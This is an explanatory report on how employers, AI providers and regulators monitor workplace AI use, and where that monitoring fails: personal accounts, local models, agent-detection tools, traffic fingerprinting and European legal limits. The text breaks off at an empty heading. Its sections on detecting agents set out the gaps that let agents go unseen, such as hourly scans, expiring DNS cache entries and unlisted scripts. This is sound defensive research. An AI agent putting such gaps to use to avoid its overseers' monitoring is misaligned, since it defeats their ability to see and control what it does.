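# Limits of usage monitoring when AI runs outside sanctioned channels

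## AI use that an employer, a provider or a regulator cannot see

Usage monitoring means tracking who uses an AI system, what they type into it and what results from the answers. Employers do it mainly to protect confidential data, and providers (the companies that run AI services) do it to catch misuse. Regulators rely on the records both keep. All of this depends on use passing through a channel where records exist, and much of it doesn't. People do company work in private chatbot accounts and on their own phones, and some run a model at home that sends no data to anyone.

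A *sanctioned channel* is a combination of AI tool, account and device that the responsible organisation has approved and can keep records of. All three must meet this condition, so an employee who uses an approved chatbot through a private login is outside the channel, even on a company laptop. The boundary is not always clear in practice. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure. Some of them described software vendors switching on AI features in products the company already used, before anyone there had assessed those features.

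### The vocabulary

The older term is *shadow IT*, meaning hardware, software or online services that employees use for work without the IT department's approval. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 scholarly works and defined shadow IT by its covertness. A database that a sales team runs itself is "business-managed IT" if the IT department knows and agrees, but shadow IT if the department doesn't know. The difference matters because an organisation can secure, budget for and audit only the databases it knows about.

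*Shadow AI* is the use of AI for work outside the organisation's approved tools and oversight. It is usually less sinister than the name suggests. The Australian interviewees mostly described colleagues drafting emails, summarising documents and looking up regulations, and they attributed the incidents they knew of to ignorance of the rules. One common form is *personal-account use*, also called "bring your own AI", in which employees work through their own AI accounts. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) treats it as a separate problem because the login belongs to the employee. The company's identity system, which normally records who signs in to what, does not handle that login.

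A *managed device* is a computer or phone on which the organisation has installed management and security software. Whether a device is managed can matter more than which AI service somebody uses on it, because software on the device can record activity that never crosses the network.

An *open-weight model* has parameters, the numbers produced by training, that anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can then use and modify the model without restriction. *Local inference* means running a model on the user's own machine. Canale and Soulis point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run models this way, produce no outside traffic. An open-weight model does not have to run locally, however. Companies such as Groq and Together AI host open-weight models on their own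 servers, so people who use these services still have a provider.

An *AI agent* is software in which a model decides on actions in a loop and tools carry them out. An agent can edit files, run commands or operate a browser, whereas a chatbot only answers. Canale and Soulis use a deliberately wide working definition that covers both a commercial coding assistant such as Claude Code and a home-made script of a few dozen lines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* limits the term to systems that plan and act with "little to no human oversight", which might exclude a closely supervised coding assistant. The wide definition is more useful for monitoring because even a small supervised script acts with all the permissions of the person who started it.

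### Three observers and one confidential report

An employer can see what happens on its own devices and network and in the accounts it pays for. A provider sees whatever reaches its servers, from any device, but it may not know which company the user works for.

Regulators mostly rely on what operators report to them. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which governs the operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, requires them to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme. Rules of this type are based on the assumption that risky activity shows up in approved systems and that someone can reconstruct it afterwards. An operator cannot report activity it did not see, so its paperwork can look complete even when such activity has occurred.

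So calling a use visible or hidden makes little sense without saying to whom. For example, an employee who wants a summary of a confidential report might have four ways of getting one. The table assumes an employer with ordinary logging and a phone on its own mobile connection.

| Route | Employer | AI provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI account on the company laptop | Who used the service and when; also the report and the summary, if the company keeps them | The report and the summary, under a business contract | Whatever the employer has to record or report |
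| Personal account on the company laptop | A connection to the AI service; the report's text only if some software inspects uploads | The report and the summary, under a private person's account | What the employer noticed and kept, or what the provider hands over on request |
| Personal account on the employee's phone | Nothing of the AI use | The report and the summary, under a private person's account | Nothing, unless it asks the provider about that account |
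| Open-weight model on a home computer | Nothing of the AI use | Nothing, since no provider takes part | Nothing, short of examining the computer |

When an employee moves from a company account to a personal phone, the employer can no longer see the use, but the provider still receives everything the employee enters, under different terms. Gordon reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023) that, in the spring of that year, OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, and that the company said it would opt business subscribers out automatically. If an employee switched to a private account, the employer could therefore lose a contractual protection as well as a log entry.

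To use AI on a phone or home computer, an employee must first get the report onto that device. The employer may have a record of the file leaving, such as an email attachment, but that record looks the same whether the employee meant to summarise the report with a model or just read it at home.

When an employee runs an AI model locally on a home computer, no provider processes the requests, so none can monitor them. This is part of the reason why misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, a point that IISD, a policy institute, highlights in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The employer cannot see the use either, because it does not manage the computer. If the employee ran the same model on a managed laptop, network monitoring would still miss it, but security software on the laptop could find the program. Canale and Soulis built a detector for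 such programs, but it does not cover unmanaged personal devices.

### Use, input and output

"Seeing" AI use can mean at least three things: knowing that someone used AI, knowing what they entered, or knowing what they did with the output. Evidence of one is of little use for establishing the others.

Some tools detect only whether AI is in use. The detector just mentioned identifies agents on Windows laptops and is designed not to read what users ask them. Data loss prevention software does examine input, by checking outgoing content for sensitive material. One of the operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed counted more than 1,300 alerts from such software in a month, and another found from its logs that staff were uploading many documents to ChatGPT. These figures show material going out, but not whether staff discarded the answers or used them, for example in a regulatory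 filing.

What happens to the output is the hardest part to observe. Bello and Hastings list it among the things an organisation can rarely see when staff use personal accounts, but a company account doesn't help much either. In the example above, the best-kept log records that the employee obtained a summary, but not whether they checked it against the report or pasted it into a board paper as their own reading. One of the Australian interviewees admitted preparing a technical report with unapproved AI, and that report presumably circulated like any other.

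Agents make AI use harder to detect in one respect, because they act with their users' permissions. When an agent edits a file, a log that names only the user's account does not show whether the employee or the agent made the change.

### From end-user computing to agents on the laptop

Employees have worked around the IT department for about as long as they have had desktop computers. At first they built their own spreadsheets and small databases. Cloud services, consumer apps and personal devices then made it very easy to get tools built by others, and researchers began to pay more attention. Klotz and colleagues found only a handful of publications on the practice a year before 2010, but ten or more in every full year from 2012. Public chatbots took even less effort to start using than cloud software. One Australian operator introduced its policy when people were already using ChatGPT,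 and they kept using it afterwards.

The best-known early case occurred at Samsung Electronics, which had allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code, as Kim reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (2023). In early April 2023, Korean media reported that several employees had given the chatbot sensitive data. According to Gordon, one had uploaded confidential source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. Around the end of April, Samsung banned generative AI tools in its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances. The chip division reduced their use but did not ban them.

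Samsung's memo to staff, which the Taipei Times (2023) described from Bloomberg's reporting, explained that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might see it. The ban covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, and the internal networks. Samsung asked employees not to enter company information into AI tools on personal devices, and warned that anyone who broke the rules could lose their job. The company thus closed the routes in the table that ran over its own equipment, but relied on good faith and fear of dismissal to limit use on personal phones and home computers.

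Samsung called the ban temporary, but about three years passed before the DX division officially allowed outside chatbots again. In the meantime the company steered staff towards Gauss, its own model. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees, and Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that Samsung would give access only to people who had completed security training. DX employees could officially use all three services from 12 June, as Nam reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). They got the enterprise versions, which Han's *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (2026) describes as including data protection and access controls. Later that month OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced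 the deployment of ChatGPT and Codex, a tool for writing software, to all Samsung staff in Korea and all DX staff worldwide. Gauss stays in use because it connects to Samsung's internal systems.

Samsung gave productivity and a free choice of tools as its reasons for reversing the ban. None of these reports includes the number of employees who had kept using ChatGPT on their own phones, so the reversal does not prove that the ban had failed. Samsung has moved the work into accounts it can administer, and OpenAI, whose chatbot prompted the concern in 2023, is now one of its suppliers.

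Canale and Soulis argue that chatbots were comparatively easy to monitor because people pasted text into a web page and network controls could see the traffic. Agents, which are newer, run on the laptop itself and reach their models by many routes, some of which look like ordinary software traffic. It is less clear how far unapproved agents have spread. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed people at infrastructure operators between December 2025 and April 2026, and none reported any unapproved agents; one said that nobody was building such things "in the dark". These operators are cautious and may well lag behind software companies. The study also gives a reason to discount their answer, because another interviewee said that colleagues had been building their own document-search systems on top of language models, and that management learned of these only when the builders wanted to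 share them.

### How much escapes, and what prohibition does to it

Anyone who wants to govern AI by monitoring its use needs to know how much use goes unmonitored, and whether bans stop that use or mostly move it to channels nobody monitors. Researchers call this move *displacement*. The two questions are hard to separate because an employer's logs can be empty both when a ban works and when it displaces use. Of the 27 Australian operators, only one reported no shadow AI, which it credited to early and comprehensive blocking. It may be right, but interviewees elsewhere in the study expected bans to push people onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". An operator where that had happened would also have reported no shadow AI.

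## How organisations monitor AI use and what each tool detects

An employer can conclude little from an empty log without knowing which tool produced it, because each kind of tool misses different AI use. Some tools monitor network traffic, while others monitor the text people send or the programs on their laptops. The infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed used commercial products such as Microsoft Defender, Microsoft Purview, CrowdStrike and Netskope. Defender and Purview are useful examples because Microsoft publishes detailed lists of what they cover.

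### Network logs

In many companies, web traffic passes through a firewall or a proxy (a server that forwards requests to the internet and logs them). A *cloud access security broker* (CASB) identifies the online applications in that traffic and can allow, log or block them. With Microsoft's CASB, a company uploads its traffic logs, and the software extracts the data and compares it with a catalogue of known applications. The CASB then reports which applications are in use, with a risk score for each.

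By default, a CASB can only find applications listed in its catalogue. According to Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores*, the company's catalogue lists over 31,000 applications and has categories for generative AI, model providers and MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to a tool or a data source). Customers can add other applications, but only if they already know about them. App makers also change their web addresses, or use different ones for the browser and phone versions, so a block may work on one version and fail on the other.

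Firewall and proxy logs vary a lot in what they record. Microsoft lists what its CASB can extract from 35 log formats. Eight of them contain no user name, and eight (not all the same ones) contain no count of uploaded bytes. Without that count, it is hard to tell an employee who uploaded a 200-page report from one who typed a short question.

Agents also complicate network monitoring. Canale and Soulis point out that a network log shows a connection to an AI provider but not the program that opened it. An approved application and an unapproved script therefore look the same if they call the same provider. Laptops spend much of their time outside the office network, where only software on the laptop can report their traffic. Network logs may also become less informative because Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, hides the name of the site a program connects to. Address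 lookups and server addresses can still reveal the site.

### Content inspection

*Data loss prevention* (DLP) software checks outgoing content and can log it, warn the user or block it. Microsoft's endpoint DLP runs on managed devices and, according to Microsoft, can stop people from pasting sensitive text into AI websites or uploading files to them. Its browser DLP, which is part of Edge, also checks typed text. In a Microsoft demonstration, the presenter types sensitive text into DeepSeek and presses submit, and the browser blocks it.

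Both kinds compare content with definitions the company has chosen, such as the format of a credit card number or a confidentiality label on a document. If an employee describes a planned merger in their own words, the text may match no definition and trigger no alert. One of the Australian interviewees said DLP worked only "to some extent".

Browser DLP coverage is also patchy. Microsoft lists 21 catalogue entries for AI services and related apps that browser DLP can cover when employees use them without a work login. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek are on the list, but Claude is not. Qwen appears under two names, so an administrator who selects only one leaves a gap. Runway and Meta AI sometimes send content in encoded form to changing addresses, which can interfere with a policy. For all these services, DLP works only in Edge on a managed Windows computer, although a blocking policy also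 stops people from opening the services in unprotected browsers. On an unmanaged computer, browser DLP protects only the company's own applications, and only in the employee's work profile.

Companies can also keep whole conversations. Microsoft requires a policy that explicitly captures content, and most of the features also need a browser extension and enrolled devices. The tools for searching conversations as legal evidence, or for keeping them for a set period, support only Edge and four services, unless the company inspects network traffic instead. Even a complete set of browser conversations would not include an agent's calls to a model from the command line.

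### Records on the laptop

Software inventories are the simplest way to look for agents on a device. They collect traces of installed products from the disk and the Windows registry, usually every few hours. An inventory can show that Claude Desktop is on a laptop, but not whether anyone uses it. It also misses what Canale and Soulis call a *product-less agent*, such as a short Python script that calls a model and runs commands. The script has no installer, so the inventory lists only Python.

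*Telemetry*, the records that devices produce automatically, shows activity as it happens. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each program that starts, each network connection, and each lookup of a web address, along with the program that made it. An employer could write a rule that flags any program that looks up an AI provider's address and then opens a shell, a program that executes typed commands. This would catch a script that runs for only a few seconds. Telemetry produces a large volume of records to collect and store, and it doesn't show tools that are installed but idle. Canale and Soulis recommend it as a complement to their own detector but did not test it.

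Security vendors have begun to search for agents directly. Microsoft says that agents on laptops run as ordinary processes that most security teams cannot see, and it has added agent discovery to Defender for Endpoint. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one person on one device appears once. The feature works from a list of 23 named agents and extensions, including Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw, but such a list would not include a home-made script. In June 2026 the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) said that the feature was still in preview and required a Plan 2 licence, and that full release should come in the second half of the year.

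### Inference from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not the size, direction and timing of its packets. AI services usually stream their answers piece by piece, so these patterns differ between models and between tasks. Canale and Soulis cite earlier research that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from the lengths of the encrypted pieces.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, and trained a classifier on packet sizes, timing and bursts. The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the type of prompt (summary, code, mathematics and so on) with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. In 2,838 recorded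 runs where several agents worked together, it identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy.

These figures come from easy conditions. The classifier had training examples of every possible answer, and Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each interaction began and ended. They also ran the models on their own server, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. An office network also carries video calls, file synchronisation and AI services that nobody has trained a classifier on, so results there are likely to be worse.

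Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used somewhat more realistic conditions and tried to tell 50 agents apart by counting packets and bytes in short slices of time. Their system, AgentPrint, scored 0.866 on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found). When the traffic also included agents the system had not been trained on, the median score stayed above 0.80.

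The method would give an employer a probable label for a stretch of traffic. Packets don't show which program on the laptop opened the connection or who was logged in, so the employer would still need evidence from the laptop itself. Yet the method can reveal things the employer has no business knowing. Zhang and colleagues tried to guess which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs with high exposure to AI, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. Regular use of a diagnostic agent could similarly suggest a health condition.

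### How the approaches compare

Canale and Soulis rated the main approaches by what each can detect in principle, but did not measure most of them. The last row is their own program. The comparison leaves out data loss prevention (DLP) because it tracks data and does not identify agents.

| Approach | Known products | Product-less agents | Local models | Laptops off the company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
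| Proxy logs and CASB | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Encrypted traffic analysis | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Software inventory | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Vendor discovery of agents | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Continuous telemetry | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Agent Detector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

No method in the table fully detects product-less agents or local models, which produce no outside traffic. An employer could narrow the gaps by combining several methods, but none reliably finds a home-made script.

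### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, and the same approach looks promising for agents without a product name. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages. But plenty of ordinary software does this too. For example, when a developer installs a package, the standard tool npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs scripts in a shell.

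Canale and Soulis describe a running program *p* by two sets of features. Its behaviour, β(*p*), covers which programs it starts and how many connections it opens and when. Its identity, ι(*p*), covers the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give the same result for both, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is a script that fetches package listings, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

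Canale and Soulis admit that the argument is trivial. Its force depends on how common near-twins are on real laptops and on how much behaviour a detector measures. A model's answer arrives in a distinctive stream, and an agent may run its next command just as the answer ends. A detector that measured such timing might separate many pairs that look identical by cruder measures, and the traffic studies suggest that timing reveals a lot. Canale and Soulis leave testing this to future work.

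Their own open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, scans a laptop every hour. Its central rule combines identity with behaviour by flagging a process that is connected to a known AI service and has started a shell or another program that runs scripts. It also checks installed software, configuration files and Windows' records of past activity against a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services and their addresses. It never reads prompts or blocks anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, the user gets a notice that they must acknowledge.

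The design reduces the intrusion on employees but doesn't remove it, because hourly findings about one person add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent. In France, an employer must tell staff about such a monitoring tool before using it, and a company with at least fifty employees must also consult its works council.

### A test on one workstation

For their test, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most kept open a shell and a connection to a real AI service, but sent their requests with an invalid key, so no model ever answered. The test also included three AI components that are not agents, such as a program that calls a model but cannot act on the answer. To check for false alarms, they added nine benign workloads. Three were exact copies of agents except that they contacted ordinary services, five were routine developer tasks, and one was a program that had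 inherited an AI-related setting but did not use AI.

All of this ran on a single laptop, five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis compared Agent Detector with three simple detectors that they also wrote. One looked only for the file names of known AI tools. The other two looked for a program with an encrypted web connection and a shell, and one of these checked only script interpreters such as Python. The table shows the majority outcome of the five runs with ordinary rights.

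| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation, but missed an agent that used a local model and one that controlled a browser without a shell. Elsewhere on the laptop, the broader rule flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. The zero for file names is weak evidence about that method, because the synthetic agents had no product names to find.

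Agent Detector's perfect score is much weaker evidence than it appears. It found two agents in only three of five runs, and it missed one of them every time when run with administrator rights. An early version raised a false alarm on one benign workload, and a later one missed four agents. Canale and Soulis fixed both faults after seeing the results, so those cases no longer count as independent tests. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.74 to 1.00, which overlaps with the interpreter rule's interval of 0.39 to 0.91. Every scan also took place within seconds of an agent starting, when it is easiest to detect.

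In a separate check on real software, run on Canale's own development laptop, Agent Detector's findings agreed with an inventory script on all nine tools the script covered. Agent Detector missed three further synthetic agents. One reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue, one had stopped before the scan, and one ran in a virtual machine whose processes Windows does not list.

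### How briefly an agent is visible

Windows lists the numerical address at the other end of a connection, but not the name of the service. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that it uses only for its own services, so Agent Detector can recognise a connection to Claude at any time. OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the reseller OpenRouter share addresses with unrelated websites, so the program has to check the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the names it has looked up.

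Canale and Soulis measured how long this works. They ran one agent for each of the four services that kept a connection open, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. In all three repetitions, no scan could attribute a connection after 295 seconds, although all the agents were still connected. OpenAI's entries expired fastest, and its connection was attributable for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another and never in the third. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss a long connection to any of these services.

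Agents that connect only now and then are hard to detect, even with a dedicated address range. One synthetic agent called Claude's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Of 40 scans at random moments while the agent was working, 15 detected it. If a similar agent worked for only 20 minutes, an hourly scan would have a one-in-three chance of running during that time, so the overall chance of detection would be about one in eight.

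More frequent scans would help and would add little overhead, since each takes about 154 milliseconds. Continuous telemetry would help more, because it could store the name lookups that the cache drops. The one-in-three figure describes a single artificial pattern, as nobody has yet measured how often real agents hold an identifiable connection.

### When agents make more tools

Canale and Soulis think detection will become more urgent because agents create software. An employee who asks an agent to automate a report may end up with a script, a scheduled task and a new MCP server, none of which the IT department has approved. Some of these may call a model themselves and create more software.

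To show what could follow, they start with traditional shadow IT. *Sₜ* is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and *Aₜ* is the number of employees who adopt them. Each adopter acquires κ tools a month, and a share δ of all tools disappears each month because the organisation retires them or people abandon them:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + κAₜ

In an organisation with *N* employees, the stock levels off at κ*N*/δ once everybody has adopted such tools. With agents, *Aₜ* becomes the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and *Xₜ* the stock of things the agents have made, which Canale and Soulis call artifacts. Each agent user adds ρ artifacts a month. A share φ of the existing artifacts can themselves act as agents, and each of those creates σ new ones a month:

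Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock still levels off at ρ*N*/(δ − σφ). If it is larger, artifacts multiply faster than they disappear, and the stock grows exponentially even if the organisation hires nobody.

The paper's example uses illustrative values of 0.5 for ρ and 0.10 for σφ. If 5% of artifacts disappear each month, the existing stock grows by 5% a month and would double in about 14 months even without new contributions from employees. If 15% disappear, the stock settles at ten artifacts per employee. That is still ten times the level in the example without agents, so better detection alone would not bring the stock back to that level.

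The model shows what to measure but gives no reason to expect runaway growth. To Canale and Soulis's knowledge, nobody has measured σ, the rate at which artifacts create further artifacts without a person's involvement. The nearest evidence they cite is that tools that change something, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in little more than a year. This shows that agents are acting more, but not that artifacts are creating other artifacts. The equation also counts a forgotten ten-line script the same as an automation with access to customer records. If people abandon most such scripts within weeks, δ may be high enough to prevent runaway growth without any detection.

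### AI features inside approved software

Several interviewees in the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found it easy to miss when vendors switched on AI features in software their organisation already used. One said the announcement might be "embedded in small text" in an update notice. Another complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and that customers cannot tell which model is running. Some employees try a new feature for a couple of days to see what it does, and security teams find themselves on "the backfoot".

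Most of the monitoring described so far looks for an unfamiliar program or destination, and an AI feature embedded in an approved application introduces neither. After an update adds the feature, the CASB report and the software inventory still list the same application as before. DLP rules for AI websites don't apply either, because the documents are already in the vendor's system.

This kind of feature can also expose information inside the company. One interviewee described AI analysis that could reveal what a colleague earns without breaking any access rule, so an access log would show nothing improper. The employee using it may already have had permission to open the underlying files but might never have found them or connected the information in them.

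The best remaining record is often the vendor's audit log, if there is one. Microsoft logs prompts and responses for its Copilot assistant, and these logs can include references to the files the assistant opened. Some of the Australian operators also switch off features they consider risky, such as agent functions, but only those they have noticed.

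## Personal accounts and personal devices

When an employee does company work in a personal AI account, the provider keeps a log of the conversation, but the employee controls it. The employer may still have some record of this use if it happens on a company laptop, but if it happens on a private phone, the employer has none until the output appears in the work. The remedies also differ, because an employer can block personal accounts on its own laptops but usually needs the employee's agreement to put software on a private phone.

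The account matters regardless of the device. If an employee signs in to the company's ChatGPT workspace on a personal phone, the conversation still belongs to that workspace, and the company may be able to retrieve it from OpenAI.

### Personal accounts on company laptops

Suppose a client asks its law firm whether anyone put a certain contract into a chatbot last year. If a lawyer used a business account, an administrator may be able to look up the conversation. If the lawyer used a personal account on a firm laptop, the network log might show a two-megabyte upload to ChatGPT and when it happened. But the firm has no copy of the conversation, no contract with the provider that covers it, and no control over how long the provider keeps it. The lawyer can delete the chat at any time, and can keep the account after leaving the firm.

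An employer can stop personal accounts from working on its equipment. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* and Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describe similar methods. The employer's network adds a list of approved workspaces to each request, and the provider refuses access to any other account. The employer has to decrypt its employees' traffic to add the list. The method does not work on a private phone with its own mobile connection.

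Some personal accounts remain partly visible to the employer. Microsoft lets people use a personal subscription to its Copilot assistant on work documents in programs such as Word and Excel. The employee pays for the AI, but access to the files still depends on the work account. Microsoft says the IT department can audit what Copilot does or switch the option off.

### What the provider holds

The provider collects technical details of the device and connection as well as the prompts and files. The type of account determines what the provider may do with this data, regardless of who owns the device.

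OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user opts out, but excludes business conversations by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google also trains on personal Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. Human reviewers read some of these chats, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google promises business customers no human review and no training outside their own domain without permission. If the user allows it, Anthropic trains on personal chats and may keep de-identified copies for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*

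Retention and access differ too. The table shows the usual terms, which have exceptions for legal and security reasons. The business columns describe the Enterprise plans of ChatGPT and Claude and the Gemini app in Google Workspace. They draw on pages for administrators such as OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* and Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*

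| Service | How long personal chats remain | Who sets the period for business chats | What the employer can obtain from business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The workspace owner, with a minimum of 90 days | Prompts, files, answers and sign-in records |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, but up to three years if a person reviewed them | Administrators, who can choose 3, 18 or 36 months | Audit logs of users' activity |
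| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The organisation's owners | Exports that may include conversations and files |

Cheaper business plans can let the employer see much less. On the smaller ChatGPT Business plan, administrators get usage statistics, but these do not let them read members' chats, and nobody can export data from the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. A company that moves its staff from private accounts to this plan gets a contract with OpenAI and has its data excluded from training, but it may be unable to answer the client's question about the client's own contract.

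Account type has less effect on the provider's safety records. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers.

### Why providers rarely know the employer

People usually open a personal account with a private email address, which does not name an employer. Providers still have some clues to where a user works. Google, for example, may use a person's general location and any work address saved in their Google account. An uploaded report may also name a company, but a consultant might handle reports from a dozen companies, and a salesperson might upload one from a competitor. To identify the employer reliably, the provider would have to search private conversations for evidence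 of where people work. Even then, its agreement is with the user, and it would normally have no reason to inform the employer.

Personal accounts are much easier to identify when they are registered with a work email address. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers who prove that they own an email domain list the personal Claude accounts registered on it. According to Anthropic's *Claim and migrate accounts on your domain*, the employer sees each account's address, plan, creation date and last active date. It can then claim all the accounts, which gives their holders 30 days to move their chats into the company's workspace or start afresh. The company can read whatever they move. Anthropic closes the remaining accounts and deletes their data, so the employer may lose the only record of what its staff entered.

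OpenAI has a narrower arrangement. Its privacy policy, which ConductAtlas reproduces, allows it to tell an employer that someone has an account under a work email address. However, OpenAI tells administrators of its Business plan that they cannot make anyone merge or delete a personal workspace.

None of this helps with accounts under personal email addresses, which a domain claim does not affect, according to Anthropic's *Respond to an Enterprise domain claim on your Claude account*. There may be many such accounts, since Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) attributes 47% of workplace AI conversations to personal identities.

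### How far European employers may look

An employer could learn much more by recording screens or reading everything that leaves its laptops. In Europe, human rights law limits this even on company equipment. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017.

Bărbulescu worked for a private company and had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help its clients. In 2007 the company told him it had monitored the account and found private conversations with his brother and fiancée, and it dismissed him. Employees knew that the company banned private use of its equipment, according to the American Society of International Law. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated his right to respect for private life and correspondence. According to the Court's Q&A, *Grand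 Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Romanian courts had failed to strike a fair balance between his interests and the company's. Among other things, they had not determined whether the company had warned him that it might monitor his messages.

Knowing about a ban is therefore different from knowing about monitoring. By the same reasoning, a rule against personal chatbot accounts would not in itself entitle an employer to read what staff typed into one. *Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees* (2017), by the digital rights group EDRi, points out that employers may still monitor staff, but national courts have to examine how they do it. The factors include whether staff were given notice, how intrusive the monitoring was, why the employer did it and whether a milder method would have worked. The Court also distinguished between monitoring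 the flow of messages and reading their content. A log of connections to AI services is thus easier to justify than a store of prompts, especially as people also ask chatbots about their health, marriages and job searches.

Data protection law also requires monitoring to be proportionate. In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a real estate company €40,000 over its surveillance of employees. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) reports that the company had run tracking software on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. The software measured the time they spent on websites the company had classed as productive or unproductive, and took regular screenshots. The company also filmed its staff and recorded sound continuously. Botchorichvili's *France* summarises the CNIL's view that working from home could not justify permanent surveillance.

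Software like this would capture much of the AI use in personal accounts, including any prompt on the screen when it took a screenshot. The decision makes constant screen capture a risky way to close the monitoring gap, but it does not settle whether a French employer may keep a narrower record, such as a log of uploads to AI sites. The CNIL regularly takes workplace surveillance cases. Of its 83 sanctions in 2025, 16 concerned workplace cameras, with fines of €5,000 to €100,000, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026). A large company could easily afford these fines, so having to dismantle the system may deter it more.

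### When the works council has a say

In many European countries, employers must also involve workers' representatives before they introduce monitoring. German works councils, which employees elect, have a particularly strong position. They have a right of co-determination over technology for monitoring staff, so the employer needs their agreement.

A manufacturer had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts and had issued guidelines for doing so. The group works council sought an injunction, which the Hamburg Labour Court refused in January 2024. According to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), the court's main reasons included that ChatGPT was not installed on company devices and that employees used their own accounts. The company and the works council also already had an agreement on browser use.

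The company required employees to label work they had produced with AI. SKW Schwarz notes that the court did not regard this as technical monitoring, because the employees did the labelling themselves. Such labels are one of the few ways to learn about AI use on a private phone, but they are reliable only if employees are honest.

The ruling let the employer proceed without the works council's agreement partly because the employer had no access to the conversations. If it had bought business accounts with logs that administrators could read, the works council would probably have had a say. A German company in a hurry may therefore find it easiest to introduce AI through the channel with the worst records. Other courts could rule differently, since this was a lower court's decision on an urgent application, and the existing agreement on browsers may have influenced it.

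### The American contrast

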